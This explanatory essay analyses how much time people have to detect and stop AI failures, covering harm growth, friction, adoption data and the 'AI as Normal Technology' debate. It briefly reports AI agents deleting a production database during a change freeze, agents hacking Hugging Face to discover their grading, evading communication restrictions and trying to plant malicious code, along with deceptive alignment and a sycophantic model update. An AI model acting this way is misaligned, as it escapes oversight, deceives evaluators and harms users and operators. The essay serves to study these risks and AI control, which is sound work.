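# Physical and social frictions and the time available to respond to AI failures

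## What is a response window, and how is it measured?

In the debate about risks from artificial intelligence, *friction* means anything outside an AI system that makes its actions take longer or cost more than computing them does. Physical friction comes from matter and energy: buildings take time to construct, cells to grow and goods to ship. Social friction comes from people and organisations, who need persuading and training and want to approve actions before they happen. Sceptics of AI catastrophe argue that friction would slow a serious failure enough for people to notice and correct it. Their critics reply that much harm moves through computer networks and automated markets, which have little friction, and that even a slow disaster can escape notice until late. The dispute is hard to settle in these terms because the outcome depends on how long the delay lasts and how quickly people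 find and fix the problem. A week's delay is ample if people find the problem on the first day and can fix it on the second, but it doesn't help if they find it on the eighth.

### The timeline

An AI failure is an event in which an AI system does something its developer or user did not intend and harm can follow, whether through error, misuse or the system's own aims. Start a clock at that event. For a while nobody in a position to intervene knows about it, and this stretch is the *detection delay*. It ends when someone able to act notices, so a customer who sees something odd but can't reach the operator does not end it. The harm meanwhile grows towards the *damage threshold*, the amount past which stopping the cause no longer prevents the outcome people feared. The *response window* is the time from detection until the harm reaches that threshold. The *response time* is how long people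 or automatic safeguards need, counted from the same moment of detection, to stop the failure. The response succeeds only if

response window > response time.

This condition depends on the time left after detection, not on the length of the whole event. A failure that takes 30 days to reach the threshold but goes unnoticed until day 29 leaves one day to act, while a failure that takes only three days but sets off an alarm in the first hour leaves almost three. Friction affects both sides of the inequality, because it can slow the harm but also slows the people responding, who need approvals and meetings.

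Computer security has a version of the same rule. The security writer Winn Schwartau states it as P > D + R, where P is the time a protection holds out against an attacker, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react. The response window is P − D. His example is a jeweller's shop whose plate glass gives no protection. Sensors detect the break-in after a second and the police take about two minutes to arrive, so the owner's loss depends on how much a thief can carry off in 121 seconds. For a computer network, he allows 10 seconds for software to detect the intrusion, two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a keyboard and two for the repair. Reacting therefore takes all but 10 seconds of the total. These figures are illustrative guesses, and optimistic ones, since he adds that notification can take as long as 64 hours.

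### Harm that doubles

Some harms grow in proportion to their present size, as an infection does while it still has plenty of people to infect. Such a harm takes a fixed time to double, its *doubling time*. If it stands at n now, then after a time t it stands at n × 2^(t / doubling time). Setting that equal to a larger size N and solving for t gives

time from n to N = doubling time × log2(N/n),

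where log2(N/n) is simply the number of doublings between the two sizes.

Suppose a harm starts at 1 unit (such as one infected computer), someone notices it at 16 units, the damage threshold is 1,024 units, and stopping it takes 24 hours. The harm doubles four times before someone notices it and six more times before it reaches the threshold, so whether the response works depends on how long each doubling takes.

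| Doubling time | Detection delay | Response window | Result of a 24-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 12 days | 18 days | Succeeds, with harm at about 20 units |
| 6 hours | 24 hours | 36 hours | Succeeds, with harm at 256 units |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 6 hours | Fails: the harm passed the threshold 18 hours earlier |

The dividing line is a doubling time of four hours, at which six doublings take exactly as long as the response.

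Earlier detection adds little time when harm grows fast. Detecting the harm at 8 units instead of 16 lengthens the window by one doubling time, which is three days in the slow case and one hour in the fast one. Even detection at the first unit would give a window of only ten hours in the fast case. Raising the threshold helps no more, since a society that can absorb twice the damage also gains just one doubling time. For a 24-hour response to stop the fast harm in time after detection at 16 units, the threshold would have to be above 268 million units. Most real harms would run out of targets before then, and growth would slow.

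Each hour cut from the response time gains an hour in every case. Reducing the response from 24 hours to five makes it fast enough in the one-hour case, which no improvement in detection alone would do.

The sceptics' argument depends on the kind of friction. Friction that slows every doubling lengthens the window in proportion, so a harm that doubles every five hours instead of every hour becomes stoppable. Friction that only delays the start, such as a two-week wait for a delivery before anything visible happens, adds to the detection delay but doesn't lengthen the window, unless somebody uses those two weeks to look for the problem.

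A long doubling time doesn't help if people notice the harm late. If they notice the harm that doubles every three days only when it reaches 900 units, it has been under way for more than 29 days and the window is about 13 hours, so the 24-hour response fails.

Epidemic models illustrate the effects of a late response. *Modelling transmission and control of the COVID-19 pandemic in Australia* (2020) compared strong distancing measures that began at 1,000 cases with the same measures begun at 2,000 cases, three days later. The later start doubled the prevalence at the peak and lengthened suppression by 24 days on average, with a standard deviation of 11 days across the simulated runs. *The tipping effect of delayed interventions on the evolution of COVID-19 incidence* (2021) modelled a society that tightens and loosens its measures as reported cases change. Successive waves died away when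 the delay in responding was short, but grew when it exceeded about eight days, roughly how long a person stays infectious in the model. Both results come from simulations, but like the arithmetic, they show that whether a delay is long or short depends on the pace of the harm.

Response time also has to include the time a measure takes to work, because an order given within the window fails if it takes effect after the window closes. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in an epidemic with a short doubling time and a long delay before interventions take effect.

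### Steady harm and harm in one step

Many harms don't double. A leaking tank loses about the same amount every hour, so the time from n to N is (N − n) divided by the rate. The difference matters most for detection. A steady harm that grows from 1 unit to 1,024 in 30 days passes 16 units within eleven hours, which leaves a window of more than 29 days. A doubling harm that grows by the same amount in the same time reaches 16 units on day 12, which leaves 18 days. At 512 units, half the threshold, the steady harm has 15 days to go and the doubling one has three. People who judge a doubling harm by its current size will tend to think they have much more time than they do.

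Chemical engineers already calculate response windows for harms that grow at a roughly steady rate, and call them *process safety time*. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) divide the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's design limit by the rate at which the temperature, pressure or liquid level is changing. They check the answer against a simulation, because real plants do not behave quite linearly. For example, one gas compressor sounds an alarm at 80°C and must not exceed 120°C. The industry guideline they apply sets a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for an operator to detect the problem, understand it, decide and act, so the temperature could rise by no more than two degrees a minute. When they simulated a closed refrigerant valve, the temperature rose much faster. The time also fell well short of the guideline in the other two scenarios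 they reported, high pressure and low liquid level. They concluded that an alarm that relies on a human response could not count as an effective safeguard in any of the three, so any protection has to come from equipment that shuts the process down by itself.

When a failure causes harm in a single step, there is no time to respond before the harm occurs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one.) The founder learned of the deletion after it was complete. If the outcome to avoid was the deletion itself, the response window was zero, and a faster response could only have helped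 with recovery.

To be useful, a warning about this kind of harm has to come before the harm does. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI developers, in most cases require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, counts as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The paper proposes raising the alarm before harm is confirmed when three conditions all hold: the window for intervening is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects.

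A system can also lose its response window if it is *tightly coupled*, meaning its parts depend on one another so closely that a fault passes from one to the next before anyone can intervene. Such a system has little slack, fixed sequences of steps and no room to pause, whereas a loosely coupled system can absorb a fault while people work out what went wrong.

*Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, contrasts two disasters at dams, which are tightly coupled systems. At Vaiont in Italy there was no warning, and thousands died. At the Grand Teton dam in the United States people had a few hours' notice, and only a few died. This is not a controlled comparison, but a few hours was evidently enough when people only had to leave.

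Perrow concluded that some tightly coupled systems with catastrophic potential should not exist. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider this too pessimistic because designers can loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic control keeps aircraft far enough apart to leave time to notice and correct a controller's mistake before it causes harm. This spacing is a deliberately designed response window. Such windows reduce capacity, so engineers don't always provide them.

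### Where the numbers come from

Each of these intervals needs a starting point, and the sources disagree on where it is. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* takes its formal definition of process safety time from an international standard, which measures from the failure to the hazardous event. Akintoye and Harrow's formula starts at the alarm, so it leaves out the detection delay. A plant could therefore have an hour by the standard's definition and five minutes by the formula.

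The start of an AI failure is even harder to date. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, dates each incident from the earliest known harm, such as the first wrongful denial or the first crash. A system's release or an unexploited flaw does not count as the start. If harm built up over time, the study uses the date of the first recorded harmful output. If the record shows only that harm was already happening by a certain date, the coders mark that date as an upper limit on the start date. These rules are sensible for counting incidents, but an AI failure can begin well before its first recorded harm, so detection delays calculated from these dates will tend to be too short.

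When the detection delay ends depends on who is looking. AI providers run automatic filters on their systems' inputs and outputs, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that no single party can see every sign of harm, and that some incidents come to light only if the people affected report them.

The figures for security breaches are firmer, though old. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) examined 1,795 publicly disclosed hacking and malware incidents and found an exact discovery time for only 150. The average was 198 days, but the times varied widely. Victims discovered about a quarter of the breaches within 20 days, while the longest recorded delay was six years, which Farhang and Grossklags think is probably a dating error. Only five cases had an exact time for when data left the victim's systems. Four of those also had a numerical discovery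 time, and in all four the data left before the breach was discovered. In one, the data left after two days and the victim discovered the breach after 15. Four cases are too few to prove much, but they show how a breach that lasts weeks or months can offer no response window if the feared outcome is the theft.

Response time depends on whether people are involved. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes a system that analyses an attack in under a minute, but notes that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the total response time. When they do, faster analysis barely shortens the response. *AIR* (2026) tested software that detects incidents caused by AI agents and repairs the damage without human involvement. The repair typically took about as long as the agent's own work, so the response was on the same time scale as the failure, which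 human teams can rarely achieve.

The damage threshold is the least certain of these numbers. Akintoye and Harrow acknowledge considerable uncertainty about the exact conditions under which equipment fails, so they use its design limit instead. A society has no design limit, so two people who agree about every speed in a scenario can still disagree about the window if one thinks the harm becomes irreversible at a thousand cases and the other at a million.

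Responding too slowly does not necessarily lead to disaster, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares the interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems with the time needed to assess each change and respond. It argues that safeguards may be adequate even if the changes come faster, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, and a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready. The paper is about the pace of AI development, not harm spreading within a single incident, where postponement is no help because the failure has already begun. But a restriction set in advance can still keep harm below the threshold, however slowly people react. The paper's example is an AI system with read-only access to a database, which cannot directly alter or delete the data.

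## Why do sceptics expect AI failures to unfold slowly?

The sceptics' argument has four parts, though few sceptics set them out separately:

1. Severe harm requires steps in the physical or social world, such as obtaining materials, building something or getting people to act.
2. Those steps take a long time compared with the time people need to respond.
3. People can see the failure while the steps are under way.
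4. Once they see it, they correct it.

The first two claims imply that harm reaches the damage threshold slowly. The third implies that it is detected soon after it begins, and the fourth assumes that the response starts promptly and works. The argument needs all four claims to hold. For example, if harm can reach the threshold entirely through software, the first claim is false and the argument fails even if the other three are true.

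### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, defend all four claims in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

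Sceptics expect AI to take decades to spread through society because they separate four stages that people often lump together. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use one, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, which can require new forms of organisation, new norms and new laws. Invention can move quickly, but the later stages have their own speed limits.

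Innovation is slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could handle harder conditions and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because safety concerns limited how much each round could expand on the last. Organisations also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each sector, and sometimes in each firm.

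New technologies also take time to spread. Electric motors had little measurable effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came once factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also changed how they hired and trained workers. Adoption is slower still when decisions have serious consequences, because people are more cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection, and found that most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old.

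To explain why institutions are cautious and slow to adopt AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis. It looked accurate in testing, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which would not be known when doctors needed the prediction. Because testing did not catch this fault, the case also shows that slow adoption doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a fault before a system is in use.

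These sceptics argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, so the pace of invention matters little for either. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They accept that capability is likely to keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent highly capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. In their view, severe harm therefore requires steps in the outside world as well as a capable system.

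Sceptics expect people to notice failures early because an AI system has to prove reliable in minor roles before anyone gives it a major one. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a literal-minded system would have failed much earlier. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important.

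A system might pass early tests by behaving well until it has enough power to stop pretending, a possibility called *deceptive alignment*. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and defences outside the system remain if both fail. The claim that people will see a failure in time depends on detection keeping up with deception.

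Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to correct failures because badly controlled AI will be too unreliable to make business sense, with regulation filling the gaps. They cite the self-driving car industry, where safer companies have done better. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads on safety, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But this is a small sample, and a crash is easy to notice and to blame on the car. They themselves contrast self-driving cars with social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a product.

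Narayanan and Kapoor also want the main defences to be downstream of the model, where an attacker has to use its output. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords, so training the model to refuse does little good. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is screening when someone tries to obtain materials. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same barriers to protect against an AI system that acts against its users' intentions. People install these frictions deliberately, so they exist only where someone has paid for them.

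Narayanan and Kapoor accept that not every danger unfolds slowly. They would leave the few tasks that need faster reactions than people have, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, to narrow automated tools while humans control the overall system. They also recommend circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a preset limit.

### Slow spread and slow failure

"Slow" in this argument mostly describes the decades over which AI spreads, not the time a single failure takes. Slow spread gives people time to learn from small failures before AI controls anything important, but a system that took 20 years to adopt can still fail in seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading may have played a part, and the new curbs on trading that followed. The curbs came too late for that crash but could help in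 the next one.

Their evidence about diffusion is therefore little help in estimating how much time there would be to respond to a single failure. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap. The economic argument is about barriers to diffusion, while the safety argument depends mainly on *control*, meaning restrictions and monitoring outside the model that limit what it can do even if its aims are unreliable. Someone could accept their evidence about electric motors and still doubt that control would stop a fast failure.

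They also limit the scope of their argument. They describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so the argument is compatible with some chance of a fast catastrophe. They leave out military AI because its capabilities are classified and its dynamics need separate analysis. They reject *fast takeoff*, a sudden leap to AI far beyond human ability, and don't try to predict what follows the advanced but controllable AI they describe.

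They also name some exceptions. An AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, and very rapid adoption might prevent regulators from intervening in time. They had not seen adoption this rapid in consequential tasks when they wrote.

### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how they were being graded. In other incidents, OpenAI's agents used an old wiki to exchange messages despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. The harm occurred while OpenAI was evaluating these agents, before deployment.

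Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), in which they say they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity because they played down how uneven its abilities are. They now call cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously. This weakens the claim that severe harm requires slow steps outside the computer, at least for cyberattacks.

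They think the incidents support their *continuity hypothesis*, that dangerous behaviour will appear in small cases before large ones. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm, and they were bad at hiding their traces.

The dates support this only in part. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), the company found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. The episode gave an early warning about future systems, but too late to stop the attack. Later agents may also hide their actions better than these did.

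Narayanan and Kapoor have also become less confident about control. In the 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that control didn't seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthroughs. In the September 2026 essay, they say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that control isn't a solved problem. They are cautiously optimistic that it can keep pace with more capable agents if companies and governments invest enough. They call the public reaction fierce, but leave open whether it will change how companies behave, which they say will test their framework.

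### Amodei's five limits, and narrower arguments

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, but he has also written about what would slow AI down. His essay on the benefits AI could bring, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at the same rate however capable the experimenter is. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible today. The fourth is constraints from humans, including laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. The last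 is physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Amodei still expects change to be fast. He suggests that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He also thinks short-term limits may ease later, as AI helps design better experiments, collect missing data or improve the clinical trial system.

Amodei's list supports the claim that important steps take time, but he doesn't use it to argue that people will notice and correct a failure. He acknowledges that the human constraints on the list mostly restrain an AI that respects them. For example, a clinical trial delays a company that obeys the law, but it wouldn't delay somebody releasing a pathogen.

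Other writers concentrate on a single friction. The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), argues that exact calculations of how molecules behave become unmanageable as the molecules get larger, so an AI system developing a new material or weapon would need to run experiments. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Will artificial intelligence destroy humanity?* (2014), stresses how much machines depend on people to keep them running. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace argues that human power doesn't come from individual intelligence alone, so a system that outthinks any one person wouldn't necessarily outcompete humanity. These are reasons to think that severe harm needs more than computation, but none shows by itself that the extra steps would give people enough time to respond, or that anyone would notice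 them.

### The reply: a more capable system would get round the limits

One detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The group argues in part that Narayanan and Kapoor overstate current frictions because they looked at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The adopters that matter most in the group's scenario are governments, armed forces and AI companies. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models, so AI could speed up AI research before the rest of the economy adopts it. The group also objects to leaving out military AI, because it considers the military central to arms races.

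It also doubts that systems have to prove themselves in minor roles first. Its example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abusive posts for hours after what the group describes as an untested update. Although the failure was public, X took Grok down only briefly, and millions of people went on using it to check facts.

The group's general reply would apply even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about all of today's frictions. It expects *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, to begin within two to ten years. The resulting systems would be so capable that limits inferred from today's AI would no longer apply. For example, self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but human teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The group attributes the difference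 to how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and thinks future systems may learn much more efficiently. It also suggests that a superintelligent system could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. It accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories, but thinks they can be overcome.

This moves the dispute from the frictions to capability. To see why, divide the time a harmful plan takes into a fixed part, F, which no amount of capability can shorten, and a part, C, which shrinks as the system carrying out the plan improves. If the system does the second part s times faster, the whole plan takes

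T = F + C/s.

Suppose a plan would take 100 days today, with 10 days spent waiting for something to grow or arrive and 90 days spent on research, negotiation and mistakes. People notice it at the start and need 14 days to stop it. If a better system does the 90 days' work ten times faster, the plan takes 19 days and people stop it in time. If it does that work a hundred times faster, the plan takes just under 11 days and they don't. Whether people can respond in time therefore depends not only on today's delay but also on how capable the system becomes and how much of the delay it can remove. However fast the system works, this plan still takes at least 10 days, so people who noticed it at the start and could stop it within a week would always be in time.

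Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the 2025 guide that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. They think F in the formula is large. Their argument is convincing for the growth of cells, but less so for permissions and habits, which a more capable system might find ways to change. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could change these much by persuasion, and predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

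They also expect the people responding to have AI, and they do not think AI will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with its help. If they are right, the response time should fall as well. In the example above, cutting it from 14 days to seven would be enough even with the hundredfold speed-up.

The AI Futures Project replies that AI can't provide a defence if the defenders' own systems are misaligned, meaning that they act against the intentions of the people who built or use them. It considers control valuable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. It compares relying on control against much more capable systems to relying on a secure web connection when a national intelligence agency is after you.

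The two sides agree that AI's role in AI research will grow continuously, but the AI Futures Project argues that continuous growth can still be extremely fast. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that achieving recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. A year later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that it "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, recursive self-improvement is closer than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, though an early stage of it needn't lead to systems as capable as the AI Futures Project expects.

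## Is AI adopted slowly enough to limit its failures?

Sceptics rely on slow adoption more than on any other friction. If hospitals, power companies and governments take decades to trust AI with important work, for most of that time a failure can do serious harm in only a few places. How much this protects people depends on how slow adoption is and whether an AI system must be widely adopted before it can do harm.

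### The evidence for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay is electricity, which took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably. They cite the economic historian Paul A. David, who found that in those decades the electrical machines called dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

This is good evidence about how long economic benefits take to arrive, but weaker evidence about harm. An owner needed a new layout and differently trained workers to profit from a motor, but the motor could injure someone the day it was connected. By David's account, dynamos had already spread widely while productivity stood still, so people were exposed to the dangers long before they saw most of the gains.

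Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about AI itself comes from an August 2024 survey. It found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was less than one percentage point. The survey also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20% of people had adopted three years after its first mass-market release. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the comparison is fair, because computers were expensive and the figures don't account for how many hours people spent using each technology.

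They also rely on their list of about 50 uses of prediction in areas such as criminal justice, where most organisations still use decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project thinks this list is out of date. A hospital that wanted a prediction tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the tool to its computers and train its staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot today can type in the treatment plan.

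### Who uses AI, and for what

Adoption figures vary widely because surveys count different things. *Access* means that a person or firm has an AI product available, and *regular use* means that they work with it often. *Delegated authority* means that the AI can act without a person approving each step, so it can do harm before anyone has checked its work. A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody acts on it, which gives that person a chance to notice the mistake.

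Access to AI is already common. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of US businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025.

The share of businesses that say they use AI is lower. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the results, shows the share rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. Most of the firms counted are small. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

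Recent Census figures on AI use can't safely be compared with earlier ones because the survey question has changed. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about any business function, and the share of large firms answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026. Much of that increase probably came from the new wording. The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, when an executive order led it to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

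Between those two changes, the share rose by 7.3 percentage points in a little under 11 months. At that rate, half of US firms would be using AI in about three more years. This is slow for software, but much faster than the 40 years that electricity took to show up in productivity. Firms have also predicted their own adoption fairly well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that they expected the share to reach 22% within six months, which was about right.

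Most use is still light, as sceptics would expect. The survey behind the 2024 figure has continued as Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. In August 2026 it found that 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs, but only 5.3% of work hours involved it. That share of hours is still above the top of the 2024 range. The share of workers using it has barely changed since November 2025, when it was about 41% according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), which draws on the same survey. Gallup's figures are higher and still rising. In the second quarter of 2026, 52% of US workers told Gallup that they used AI in their jobs, although only 15% used it daily (Semafor, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*, 2026).

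Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call current adoption "widespread but shallow". According to Equitable Growth's summary of their findings, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, found a similar pattern when they surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most of the executives' firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

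Delegated authority is the hardest of the three to measure. The closest figure comes from a McKinsey survey, published in August 2026, that asked organisations whether they were scaling up AI agents. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* reports that 40% of those with annual revenue above $1 billion said yes, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. So delegation is growing quickly where a single failure could affect the most customers and staff. But the figures don't show how much authority the agents have, since an agent that sorts invoices counts the same as one that pays them.

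Light use of AI can still be risky. The AI Futures Project points out that one session with a chatbot can matter a great deal, citing reports that the US government used AI to work out its 2025 tariffs, though the government denies this. The share of work hours spent using AI is a poor measure of danger, because a single instruction to delete a database takes almost no time.

### Has AI spread quickly into consequential work?

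In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had not seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation hindered it. Health care is a good test of this, since mistakes there can kill. In the Census survey, AI use in health care and social assistance has been slightly above average throughout. It rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, although the last figure may be partly noise, since it was 24.8% two weeks earlier.

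This doesn't show that AI is making medical decisions, because the sector includes child care, and a clinic that uses AI only for billing counts as a user. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports a Census survey of workers in which the most common uses were searching for information (37%) and drafting text (32%). Smaller shares of workers used AI for medical care or managing supply chains.

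The AI Futures Project has more direct evidence, though it is older. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor count an individual's decision to use a technology as adoption, so a doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT has adopted AI for a consequential task. If these figures are roughly right, many doctors had done so within about two years of ChatGPT's release, so Narayanan and Kapoor's statement was already doubtful for advice in 2025.

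The argument that slow adoption limits AI failures holds up better for decisions delegated to AI. None of these figures shows hospitals or courts letting a language model decide cases by itself. The surveys provide very little information about industrial control, because the Census Bureau gets the same answer from a factory that lets AI run its pumps as from one that uses it to write advertisements.

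Informal use also weakens the link between slow adoption and early detection. When an institution adopts AI formally, it has several chances to find a fault as it tests the tool, signs the contract and trains the staff. A doctor or lawyer who opens a chatbot on their own skips these steps, so the institution may not know that it is exposed or that something has gone wrong. Small firms seem to be in this position. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had been through the bank's small-business training programme. About 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it. The share of AI users who relied on it for financial analysis and planning had risen from 18% to 42% in two years. These owners are probably not typical, but others seem unlikely to have stricter policies.

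### Updates reach every user at once

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about habits applies to people who haven't yet adopted AI. They concede that software can be made available on billions of devices at once, but say people still take time to change how they work. Someone who uses an AI product every day has already made that change. When the developer alters the product, that person gets the new behaviour without having to decide anything, however long adoption took.

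In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and the update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which gives the timeline, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

| April 2025 | What happened |
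|---|---|
| Before release | Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users look good. Some expert testers say the model feels slightly off. OpenAI releases it anyway. |
| Thursday 24 | The rollout begins. |
| Friday 25 | The rollout is complete. |
| Sunday 27 | It becomes clear to OpenAI that the model is not behaving as expected. Late that night, OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. |
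| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |

OpenAI detected the problem about three days after the rollout began. A partial fix followed within a day, and a full fix about two days after detection. This was quick by the standards of most industries, but everyone who was going to receive the update had it by Friday, so there was no early stage when the problem was still small. The update had been running at full scale for about two days before OpenAI could see the problem clearly.

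A slower rollout might not have helped much, because OpenAI had already run a small trial, and the people in it liked the new model, as one would expect when a model flatters its users. OpenAI thinks one cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the flattery and the trial's results both depended on what users liked. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, and OpenAI now says it was a mistake to overrule them.

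OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good, and in some cases to add a testing phase for volunteers. Both steps deliberately add friction before the model affects anyone outside the trial.

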